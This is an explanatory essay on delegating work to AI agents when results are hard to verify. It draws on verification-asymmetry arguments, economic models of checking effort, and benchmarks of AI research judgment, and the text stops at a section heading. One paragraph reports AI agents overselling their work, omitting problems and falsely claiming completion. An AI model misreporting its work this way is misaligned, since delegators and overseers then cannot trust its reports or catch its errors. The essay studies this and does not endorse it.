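# Delegating Work to AI When the Results Are Hard to Check

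## What makes some AI work hard to check?

Delegation means giving a task to someone else while remaining responsible for the result. Delegators, the people or organisations that give tasks away, have long relied on employees, contractors and hired experts. They now also rely on agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, using tools such as web browsers and spreadsheets. The delegator then has to check, or verify, whether the result is good enough, which is a separate activity from producing it.

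Suppose a battery maker wants to know whether to start selling in a new country. It asks an AI agent, and a few hours later receives a fluent memo containing a recommendation to enter the market, a sales forecast, and a statement that a search found no patent that would block the product. The managers can confirm the arithmetic in an afternoon, but they can't determine in that time whether the recommendation is right, whether the forecast will hold, or whether a blocking patent exists. The reason is different in each case.

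Checking a task can take much less work than doing it, or much more. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, because the solver must try many candidates against the constraints, but anyone can check a finished grid quickly. Wei's July 2025 essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the opposite example of a rule to eat only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to state but years to test on a general population. Other tasks take about as much work to check as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, or writing a data-processing program that somebody else must follow closely enough to be sure it works.

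Work is hard to check when there is no reliable way to check it without a lot of time, effort or money. Its format does not matter. A forecast can be a single number and still be hard to check on the day it arrives, while any layperson can try out a large website in minutes, even though it takes a team of engineers years to write.

### Why training favours checkable tasks

The difference matters for AI in particular because of how developers train it. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. A task that comes with a good check therefore comes with a ready-made grader. Wei condenses this into a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. Five properties make a task easy to verify in the sense that training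 needs:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: a check of any one solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalability: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the check ranks solutions to the same problem from worse to better, instead of only passing or failing them.

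Speed and scale allow many small adjustments to the model, and low noise means that each adjustment goes in a useful direction. One of Wei's examples, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 unit hexagons, has all five properties. Google's AlphaEvolve system made progress on this problem by repeatedly guessing and checking. The battery maker's sales forecast has objective truth, since everyone will accept the audited figure, and continuous reward, since forecasts can be ranked by how far they missed. But the figure is years away, and it will be a noisy measure of forecasting skill because careless forecasters are sometimes lucky.

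Wei's law is an interpretation of the history of deep learning, and the essay offers no measurements to support it, but later observations fit it. According to *benchmarking real work*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, models do much better on tasks where they can measure their own progress. The post calls this common lore, though strong results in mathematics and programming support it. The evidence is also biased, according to the post, because benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, include too few tasks that are hard to grade. Their scores therefore probably overstate the models' ability. Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks*, written from the perspective of people who build such tests, also acknowledges that important real-world tasks seldom have short answers that are simply right or wrong.

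An agent's own account of its work also gets less reliable when the work is hard to check. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, describes AI systems that oversell what they have done, leave out problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks and on tasks that a program cannot easily check. This is a practitioner's account and gives no failure rate, but it suggests that the agent's report is a poor substitute for a check.

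Some tasks look uncheckable only because the attempts are still poor. In *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (August 2026), 12 models released over three years each made three attempts to reproduce one AI-safety experiment from 2018. Each attempt was scored on how many of 14 requirements it met. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when judged simply as right or wrong, but the number of requirements met rose from GPT-3.5 onward. The 2023 attempts were so far from correct that a grader would have found almost no difference between them, and an observer might well have called the task unverifiable. This is a single task with a known right answer, so it doesn't show that strategy advice will also become easier to check. It does show that "hard to check" partly describes the available checks, which can improve. Wei similarly points out that once someone has prepared an answer key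 or a good set of test cases, every later check takes little effort.

### Where the difficulty comes from

Ground truth is the answer or outcome, where one exists, against which people finally judge a result. In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) distinguishes work whose ground truth lies in human judgment from work whose ground truth lies in the world. In his view, checking against human judgment takes far fewer resources than checking against the world. The battery maker can ask a reader whether the memo is clear, but it has to wait to see what customers do before it knows whether the forecast is right.

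Asking readers is an easy check only if they agree, though. Two experienced managers may read the same memo, and one may find it crisp while the other finds it glib. No further fact would show that either is mistaken. More time or money will not remove this difficulty, because it comes from the lack of an agreed standard. It affects the memo's prose more than anything else in it.

The sales forecast is hard to check in time because actual sales are known only after the decision that the forecast was supposed to inform. The standard for judging it is clear once the company has written down what counts as a sale and over which period.

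Waiting does not help to check the recommendation either. If the company enters the market and loses money, it learns that entering went badly, but not what would have happened if it had stayed out. Perhaps a rival would have taken the new market and used the profits to attack the old one. If the company stays out, it learns even less. The outcome also depends on the product, the price, the sales team and the exchange rate, so it is hard to tell how much the advice contributed. The alignment researcher John Wentworth (quoted more fully below) imagines a similar problem, in which a product works only if each of 100 workers does their part. If the product fails, the worker who built one small connector cannot tell, even in hindsight, whether they did the job properly, because isolating the faulty part would be a large project in itself.

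The company could run the experiment by entering the market, but that would spend the money the memo was meant to protect. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note by a staff member of the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for research on AI risks, describes the general trade-off. Giving a new drug to patients tests it directly but may kill them, while a petri dish test is safe but may not predict what happens in a body. Similarly, a survey of buyers or a trial in one city would put less of the battery maker's money at risk, but might not predict how the whole market would respond.

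The patent statement is hard to check because it is a claim about what the search did not find. If the agent had found a blocking patent, a lawyer could have read it and confirmed the problem. But a report of "none found" looks the same whether no such patent exists or the search missed it. Cook describes the general problem in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* by asking, "how do you know whether you've looked hard enough?" For some mathematical problems, the solver can produce a certificate of infeasibility, a proof others can verify that no solution exists, but a patent search produces no such proof.

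The body of the memo contains market sizes, tariffs, competitors' prices, and a regulator's decision from last spring. Each item has a correct answer, and a manager can look up any one of them, but looking up all of them means redoing most of the research. Wei observes that checking every statement in an essay may well take longer than writing it did. The ratio of checking time to writing time is even higher when an agent writes the essay in minutes. How much checking a delegator should do is a separate decision problem.

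### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

The discussion so far assumes that a person who looks closely at a result will judge it correctly, which is not always true. Jan Leike introduced terms for this problem, "crisp" and "fuzzy", in November 2024 on the blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, builds on them. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Most work falls somewhere between the two.

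A task that is hard to define can still be easy to check. Hardly anyone could define what makes an image a picture of a bus, but everyone can tell whether a photograph has a bus in it. Bowkis and colleagues therefore single out hard-to-supervise tasks, those on which human judgment of the result is systematically flawed. Adding reviewers helps when their errors are random, because the errors tend to cancel, but when reviewers all err in the same direction, it only adds confidence to the same mistake. The paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light supposedly travelled. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without good evidence, so polling them in 1880 would not have exposed the error. They gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

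Physics recovered because its hypotheses are easy to test, but the paper notes that testing is a weaker remedy in fields such as psychology. Business strategy seems closer to psychology, since a company may enter a given market only once.

Being fuzzy is thus different from being hard to check. The sales forecast has a crisp criterion but is hard to check today, while the bus is a fuzzy case that is easy to check. Bowkis and colleagues even place writing among the fuzzy tasks that are easy to supervise, because, they argue, readers can give a reliable training signal. This is plausible for a clear paragraph but less so for a ten-page strategy memo, whose readers may mistake fluency for sound reasoning. Experts also disagree about prose more than the classification suggests.

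Training a model on human approval makes flaws in reviewers' judgment more harmful. It removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss, so the remaining errors are concentrated where review is weakest. Bowkis and colleagues make this argument about AI systems that do safety research, but it also applies to any reader whose approval shapes the product, including the board of a battery company.

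### Is checking easier than producing?

Much of the case for delegation rests on the idea that people can recognise good work even if they couldn't do it themselves. Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, holds a strong version of this view. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he wrote that in research and development verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". Wentworth thinks this is badly wrong, and the two have debated it publicly.

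Wentworth, in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, traces the idea that checking is easier than solving to theoretical computer science. The textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, defines P as the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most experts believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems are easy to check but hard to solve. But NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture supports only the claim that checking is easier than solving among those problems.

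Outside that class, checking can be harder than producing. Writing a computer program that eventually halts is easy, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. A simpler example, from one reader of the post, is multiplying two large prime numbers. Anyone can do it, but a person given only the product has to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors.

Christiano replies in the comments that a delegator can reject work that is hard to check and ask for work that is easier to check. A worker asked for a pile of sand more than six inches tall can make one twelve inches tall, which is clearly tall enough without measuring. If the worker delivers a pile 6.0000001 inches tall, the delegator can ask for a taller one instead of trying to measure it. Similarly, the delegator can reject a program if it is not obvious that it halts. The impossibility result applies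 to a checker who must judge every conceivable program, but a delegator needs only one that is clearly acceptable. Another commenter adds that the delegator can ask for evidence along with the result. For example, whoever multiplied the two primes can supply them, which makes the check easy.

Wentworth replies that this works until someone searches, deliberately or not, for results that look plainly good but are not. The checker then does have to cope with every possible input. He argues that reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. If missing an error carried a death sentence, almost nobody would think themselves fit to review. Christiano replies that nobody would be fit to write papers on those terms either, and that delegation needs a meaningful probability of catching a fault.

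Christiano also separates finding a flaw from confirming one. It is extremely hard to tell whether software has a security hole, but usually easy to confirm a hole once someone has pointed it out, which other AI systems can do. He asks for a counterexample, a hole that is hard to confirm even after someone has pointed it out. Wentworth replies that the lack of known counterexamples is very weak evidence, because people would mostly fail to notice them even if they were common. He suggests looking for one in a contest in obscure programming. Christiano answers that he has looked at a similar contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and that laypeople can recognise those tricks fairly quickly once someone shows them where to look. He adds that if a claimed hole stays in dispute, attacking the system can settle the matter. That is a good answer for software,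 where such a test is available on demand, but there is no equivalent test for the memo's recommendation.

A third participant raises what looks like the most serious difficulty for Christiano's side. A delegator can easily confirm a problem that someone points out, but it is harder to confirm that there are no problems. The delegator can therefore fix one reported flaw after another without ever knowing that none remains.

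Wentworth (2024) argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that a keyboard, chair or refrigerator picked at random and researched in depth will usually turn out to have faults that its owner would gladly have paid to avoid. The owner did not know what to look for, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix them. Two researchers, Rohin Shah and Mark Xu, object that Christiano claims only that checking is easier than producing, not that it is easy. Xu adds that Christiano regards judging job candidates as a hard problem. Christiano did not reply. The objection is fair, since a buyer who overlooks a refrigerator's faults would hardly do better by building one. But it does not refute Wentworth's observation that manufacturers can leave in faults that buyers don't know to look for, however easy the rest of the product is to inspect.

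Wentworth has shown that checking work is not always easier than doing it, and that the faults most likely to survive are those the delegator would not think to look for. Christiano has shown that a delegator rarely needs a check that works on everything, provided that a plainly good version of the work can exist and the delegator can easily reject the others. Parts of the memo meet those conditions. The managers can return a table without sources and ask for one with sources, and if a second searcher finds a blocking patent, a lawyer can read it the same day. But no redraft will make it plain that no such patent exists. The managers can also send the recommendation back as unconvincing and will probably get a more convincing one, but unless the agent has found something new, they will know no more about the market than before.

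## When is it worth delegating work that cannot be fully checked?

The battery maker's managers cannot confirm the whole memo. They could do the research themselves, accept the memo as it stands, or spend some time looking for errors and redo whatever turns out to be wrong. Each option has drawbacks, and research done by hand can be wrong too. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this choice mathematically. In the model, a worker (here, the manager who commissioned the memo) decides whether to delegate and how hard to check, and an employer (the company) bears the consequences.

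### What a check is worth

In the model, the worker gains a benefit if the task succeeds and suffers a loss if it fails, and any effort lowers the payoff. The paper's default values, in arbitrary units, are a benefit of 8 and a loss of 6. The worker succeeds with probability 0.75 and the AI with probability 0.65, and there is no deduction for running the AI. Suppose the effort of doing the task by hand lowers the payoff by 4. The expected payoff is then 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 4 = 0.5 from working by hand and 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1 from accepting the AI's work unchecked. Delegating has the higher payoff because the effort saved outweighs the AI's higher chance of failure.

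The worker can also check the AI's work. They choose an effort s between 0 and 1, which lowers their payoff by s. If the AI has made an error, they notice it with probability D(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), where α is their checking skill. With no effort they notice nothing, and each increase in effort helps less than the last because they find the obvious errors first.

Checking changes the outcome only when the AI is wrong and the worker notices. The worker then redoes the task by hand, which costs 4 and succeeds with probability 0.75. Moving from failure to success is worth 14 (the benefit of 8 plus the avoided loss of 6), so a 75% chance of it is worth 10.5, or 6.5 after paying for the extra work. The AI is wrong 35% of the time, so catching every error would be worth 0.35 × 6.5 = 2.275. The gain from checking is therefore:

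2.275 × D(s) − s

For a worker with skill α = 1, this gain is largest when the return on a little more effort equals the effort added, which happens at (1 + 2s)² = 4.55, or s ≈ 0.57. At that effort, the worker catches about 53% of the AI's errors and gains 0.64, for a total payoff of about 3.7. A less skilled worker gains less from the same effort. The first bit of effort returns 4.55α per unit, so a worker with α below about 0.22 does best not to check at all.

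The employer has more at stake, with a default benefit of 14 and a loss of 12. It bears only 0.3 of the worker's effort costs, for example through pay. The table gives both payoffs, with α = 1 in the rows that involve checking.

| Way of working | Chance of success | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 0.75 | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| Delegated, unchecked | 0.65 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegated, with the worker's preferred effort (s ≈ 0.57) | 0.79 | 3.7 | 8.1 |
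| Delegated, with full effort (s = 1) | 0.83 | 3.6 | 8.9 |

Unchecked delegation makes the worker better off and the employer worse off, even though the worker is neither lazy nor mistaken about the AI. Both do better when the worker delegates and checks the result competently than when the worker does the job by hand. But the worker stops checking sooner than the employer would like. The employer wants full effort on the check, which would leave the worker only about 0.1 worse off.

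A little checking may not be enough to protect the employer. With these numbers, a worker with skill between about 0.22 and 0.38 does check, but catches so few errors that the employer would still have been better off with work done by hand.

A better AI can also leave the employer worse off. One example is a fast worker who can do the task by hand at a cost of 1 and has no skill at finding the AI's errors. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, this worker prefers to work by hand, and the employer's payoff is 7.2. If the AI improves to 70%, the worker starts delegating without checking, and the employer's payoff falls to 6.2.

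As one remedy, Huang and colleagues consider paying workers for checking that the employer can observe. In the example, a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort lowers the skill at which checking becomes worthwhile from 0.22 to about 0.18. The battery maker could, for instance, pay for a log of the sources a manager opened. But such a log records only effort, and a manager who knows this may open many sources without reading them closely.

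### When checking finds almost nothing

Huang and colleagues treat α mainly as a trait of the worker, but it must also depend on the work. A manager may find a wrong sum in the memo in ten minutes, yet study the recommendation all afternoon and learn almost nothing about whether it is right. α is close to zero for the recommendation, so delegating it has to be worthwhile without a check.

In the model, delegating without checking is worthwhile if the labour saved is worth more than the successes lost. For the employer in the example, the saved labour is worth 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, and the employer loses 0.26 for each percentage point by which the AI's success rate falls below the worker's. The worker succeeds 75% of the time, so the employer gains if the AI succeeds more than about 70% of the time. The worker gains if the AI succeeds more than about 46% of the time. When the AI's success rate is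 between 46% and 70%, workers will want to delegate work that their employer would rather they did themselves.

An employer benefits from delegating work to an AI that is at least as good at it as the person who would otherwise do it, even if nobody can check the result. But judging this requires knowing how often each succeeds, and a company seeking strategy advice knows neither rate. Auditing a sample of past tasks may provide an estimate if their outcomes eventually become clear. In an extension of the model, Huang and colleagues find that workers who overestimate the AI delegate too much, while those who underestimate it do more by hand and lose some of the possible gains.

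The model also leaves out false alarms. Its worker sometimes misses an error but never rejects correct work. This is a reasonable simplification for arithmetic, but a manager reading a recommendation may reject sound advice because it conflicts with a favourite plan. Including false alarms would lower the estimated value of checking, especially for fuzzy tasks, where there is no agreed standard.

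Assuming that using the AI takes no effort is another simplification, because somebody has to write the brief. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) proposes a model that includes this work and classifies tasks by how much of them is new and how far a machine can check the result. Routine bug fixes need little human effort whatever their size. Product strategy is in the group that needs the most, because a person must both specify what is wanted and check what comes back, and both jobs grow with the size of the task. Better checking reduces the effort of checking but not of specifying, since a person can learn that a result is wrong without learning what the right one would be.

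### Two cost curves and four zones

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) ask the same question about a whole economy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work.) They give every task a cost to automate and a cost to check.

The cost of automating a task is its complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge, so it falls as computers improve. The cost of checking the work is an expert's wage times the time until it is clear whether the work was good, divided by the expert's experience. The waiting time counts even if reading the work takes an hour, because whoever vouches for the work is responsible for it until then. Experience lowers the cost because an experienced expert can often predict the outcome.

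Experts may not make checking cheaper overall, though, because they also charge more. Suppose wages rise with experience to the power of 1.5. An expert with four times the experience then earns eight times as much per hour, so even if they finish the check in a quarter of the time, it costs twice as much.

Automation is worthwhile if it costs less than a human wage, and checking is affordable if it costs less than the budget for it. These two limits divide tasks into four zones. The last column gives examples for the battery maker.

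| Zone | Cheaper to automate than to pay a person? | Affordable to check? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Adding up the forecast's figures |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Recommending whether to enter the market |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a machine that a test run can confirm is working |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Building a relationship with a distributor over many years |

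The recommendation belongs in the second row because feedback on it takes a long time to arrive. Catalini and colleagues name corporate strategy as a field where work is usually too expensive to check.

The paper measures the danger by a "measurability gap", the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. This gap can be zero even when some tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Suppose agents can cheaply do 60% of tasks and people can afford to check 60%, but only 40% of tasks are in both groups. The gap is zero, but 20% of tasks can be done cheaply by agents and are too expensive for people to check. The paper acknowledges this and treats the gap as only a rough gauge of what matters, which is the size of this "runaway-risk zone".

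Catalini and colleagues prove four propositions, but the results follow largely from their assumptions. For example, they prove that agents can eventually do every task cheaply as computing power grows. This follows directly from their cost formula, which divides a fixed number by computing power, so the cost eventually falls below any wage. The formula for the cost of checking does not include computing power, so in the basic model that cost does not fall as computing power grows. Better monitoring tools and training can still lower it, and the paper recommends both.

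The paper also argues that automation can make checking more expensive by reducing expertise. People gain experience by doing work or practising it, and lose it over time, so expertise will decline if automation takes over the work and nobody replaces it with practice. As support, the paper cites an earlier study that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This is consistent with juniors losing opportunities to train, but it doesn't measure whether anyone has become worse at checking.

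Under the remaining propositions, AI systems drift from human intentions if oversight stops while the gap is positive, and stricter liability, more practice and faster feedback all increase the share of tasks people can practically check. The drift, too, comes from an equation that the model assumes.

Catalini and colleagues' most dramatic claims go beyond what they prove. They predict that competition may lead to a "Hollow Economy", with enormous output but little of real use, and that using one AI to check another will create false confidence because both make the same mistakes. They model these correlated errors as a penalty, which they assume is large but do not estimate. They sketch most of this part of the argument and leave the full formal treatment to a later version.

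They do derive there that firms check too little if they bear only part of the harm from failures, which matches the example of the worker and the employer above. This is a standard result in economics about harm that falls on others, and it doesn't depend on how quickly AI improves. For the battery maker, it suggests that whoever decides how hard to check the memo should bear a good part of the loss if the memo is wrong.

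### How much effort does checking take?

Neither model measures how long people spend checking. Karen Feigh, who studies how people work with automated systems at Georgia Tech, reviews some of the evidence in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an article republished by the Kansas Press Association. She cites productivity gains in office work, but also a randomised trial from July 2025 in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI while believing they had been faster. She concludes that the studies do not show a universal verification "tax". The 19% figure covers the whole job and does not separate out the time spent checking. The developers also used much weaker AI than is available in late 2026.

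Huang and colleagues come closer to isolating the time spent checking, using existing data on doctors who read chest X-rays with and without AI. They look at one clinician and count a case as correct only if it matches expert labels on all 14 conditions. Of 38 cases, the clinician got 17 right alone, the AI got 14, and the clinician with AI got 15. Using the AI cut the average time per case by about a third. According to their model, the clinician spent over 90% of the remaining time checking, yet caught only about 9% of the AI's errors.

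That would be very little gain for the effort, but the 9% depends on a single extra correct case. The figure also assumes that the clinician started from the AI's answer and did everything else to check it, though the clinician may have just read the X-ray as usual. The paper uses the exercise to illustrate how to fit the model to data. In slides for a July 2026 conference presentation, Huang and colleagues list future work that includes measuring these effects in real workplaces and extending the model to several workers and to changes over time.

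*The Checking Problem* (2026) measures how much of an AI tool's output needs checking in regulated firms. If the tool doesn't indicate its confidence, reviewers have no basis for skipping anything and have to check all of its output. When the tool had to cite sources and state its confidence, reviewers could skip about half and still keep errors within the permitted limit in 17 of 20 test configurations. Having the tool check its own work reduced the share needing review only from 49% to 44%. It also made the tool take 2.3 times as long, and it was the only arrangement that exceeded the error limit.

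These percentages measure how much people must review, not how long each review takes. Setting the confidence threshold also requires answers that someone can mark right or wrong. The battery maker could get such answers for tariffs and competitors' prices, but it has no set of past market-entry decisions with known correct answers. The managers therefore could not use a confidence figure attached to the recommendation to decide whether it is safe to skip reviewing it.

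The length of an output is a poor guide to how long it will take to check. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a paper on AI in research, argues that checking time depends on how new the claim is, what evidence exists, how much the reviewer knows and what is at stake. The memo's one-sentence patent statement could take longer to check than its ten pages of market figures.

People also check less when they are short of time or knowledge. In *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), a study of hackathons, participants who preferred to review AI output in small pieces described accepting larger pieces with less scrutiny under time pressure. In fields they didn't understand well, they could not reliably judge the output. Being responsible for the result leads people to check more. Software practitioners interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*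 (2026) described extra work to question and justify what AI had produced, and one felt obliged to go through results line by line. Both studies rely on participants' accounts of their own work, so they give reasons for checking more or less but don't measure how long checking takes.

Feigh adds that it is hard to know when to stop checking. Someone writing a memo can usually tell when it is good enough, but someone checking it does not know whether it contains an error or what the error would look like. She compares this to airport security, where screeners miss unusual threats more often than common ones. As AI improves, its errors become rarer, so each one may be harder to notice, and a manager who has found nothing wrong in twenty memos has little motivation to read the next one carefully. The model does not account for this because it treats checking skill as fixed.

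An automated first check can weaken attention further. Fahn and Li, writing about incentives at work, cite evidence that people scrutinize something less once an algorithm has checked it. If the battery maker's agent reports that it has verified its sources, the managers may check fewer of them, even though they have no more reason to trust that claim than the rest of the memo.

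## How good is AI at judgment calls and strategy advice, and how would anyone know?

Delegating work that nobody can check makes sense only if the AI succeeds often enough, and nobody has a reliable success rate for strategy advice. The closest evidence is about AI's judgment in research, mostly AI research, because AI companies and their critics want to know how soon AI could take over its own development. Choosing which study to run is a little like choosing which market to enter, because in both cases someone commits money and months of work before learning whether the choice was good.

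### Long tasks and judgment-heavy tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, is best known for measuring models' time horizons. It times people on a set of mostly software tasks, and a model's time horizon is how long a task takes people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes. The horizon of leading models had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

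The pace of improvement is better established than the horizons themselves. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January set and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty about human times through the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Tenfold increases in the horizon also vary in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

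A long horizon on such tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, which infers horizons from general capability scores instead of measuring them. But OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original set.

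METR's November update therefore added tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. The article also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true if a design can clear the bar and still not be worth using.

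In an earlier test, in June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But on a separate, open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. These mistakes would do a lot of damage in a market-entry memo and would be hard to spot, because every figure could still be correct.

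### Scoring choices by what happens next

For some research decisions, a measurable result soon shows whether the choice was good. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) contains eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test plays the researcher. It describes an experiment in words, a second AI system writes the code and runs it, and the researcher reads the results and decides what to try next. The second system is the same in every run, so differences in the results reflect the choice of experiments rather than programming skill. Each run has 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip and ends with a numerical score on data the researcher has not seen.

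Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best attempt at each problem became the expert baseline. The main measure is how much computing time a model needs to reach a given score. If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2.

Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 relative to the expert baseline, at an average cost of $282 a run, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because a model's multiplier can vary greatly between problems. Since December 2025, the multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores have grown much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have mainly become faster at reaching the result a good expert would.

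This is the best result for AI judgment in any of these tests, but Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge how much the set-up helps. Scoring usually takes under ten minutes and has little noise, so the researcher can quickly tell whether the last idea worked. They also wrote "messy" versions of four problems, which withheld the scoring rule and told the model only that a hidden score existed. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the experts had the scoring rule.

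The runs without the rule are perhaps more informative. Both models built their own tests of progress in almost all of them. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled its guess at the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and the resulting scores often predicted the real ones poorly. An agent advising the battery maker always has to build its own test, because nobody can score an entry plan for it. It has to pick a stand-in, such as market growth or the number of competitors, and its advice can be no better than that stand-in.

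The human experts kept one clear advantage in telling real improvements from random variation. The strongest of them first measured how much the score varied when nothing important had changed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation. Treating one good quarter in a neighbouring country as a trend would be the equivalent error in a strategy memo.

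*TasteVal* also assigns the problem to the researcher, so it does not test whether a model can tell which problems are worth solving. It requires little originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system compare 540 of the models' final submissions with the published literature, and it found none with a truly new component. The human submissions had none either, so this did not put the models at a disadvantage.

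Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress may slow if further gains start to depend on new ideas. In runs with a multiplier of at least 0.5, most of the submissions they examined combined several known methods, using each essentially as published. A program also scored every submission on the hidden data, so nobody had to rely on a model's own account of its performance, whereas the battery maker will have only the agent's memo.

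### Scoring choices by agreement with experts

Most judgment calls can't be scored within ten minutes, so researchers ask people to judge the answers instead. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers rated them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The benchmark keeps only the 92 pairs of proposals that were rated at least two points apart and about which the raters felt strongly confident.

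Even on these clear cases, other researchers agreed with the labels only an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed 60% of the time. Almost every other model, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, was statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Fable 5's own lead over guessing is thin, at about 55 correct pairs compared with 46, and luck alone would typically move the count by about 5.

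The models and the people were not tested in quite the same way, but the difference should have favoured the models. They saw both proposals side by side, while the human figure comes from scores that researchers gave to each proposal separately. Part of the models' trouble seems to be that when both proposals answered the same research question, they paid too much attention to how closely each one answered it. On 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%. A strategy adviser with the same habit would prefer the plan that fits the brief most closely, even if the question in the brief was the wrong one.

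One reader commented on the *TASTE* post on LessWrong that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. That is a fair complaint about the level of the scores, since both models and researchers might do better with hours to search the literature.

The more basic limitation is that *TASTE* measures only agreement with the experts. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to useful results. If safety researchers share a mistaken belief about what works, a model that rejects it will lose marks, so the test cannot show that a model's judgment is better than the experts'.

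In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026), Hall and Myers tried to get around this by having graders compare AI proposals directly with an expert's work. For the test, which they call SnyderBench, they asked 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, to propose studies of American politics, and collected more than 260 usable proposals. PhD candidates and AI graders compared each proposal with a condensed version of a paper by the political economist Jim Snyder, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly and which study would teach more about something important.

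GPT-4 beat Snyder's papers on design only 9% of the time. From January 2026 onward, almost all the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic won more than half the time. Earlier models had compared states that adopted a policy with states that did not, which cannot separate the policy's effect from whatever led those states to adopt it. The newer ones looked for natural experiments, where something close to chance decides who is affected. The models still mostly lost on the importance of the question.

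Both results should be discounted somewhat. Snyder's designs, some of them decades old, had to work with existing data, while a proposal only has to look convincing on the page. The human graders also did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers therefore leave open whether the models lack a sense of what matters, or whether "a good question" in political science is too loosely defined for anyone to be measurably good at asking one. They also suggest that people may value a question partly because a person came up with it. If the graders have no common standard, the models' low marks are weak evidence that their questions were bad.

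### Why the results diverge

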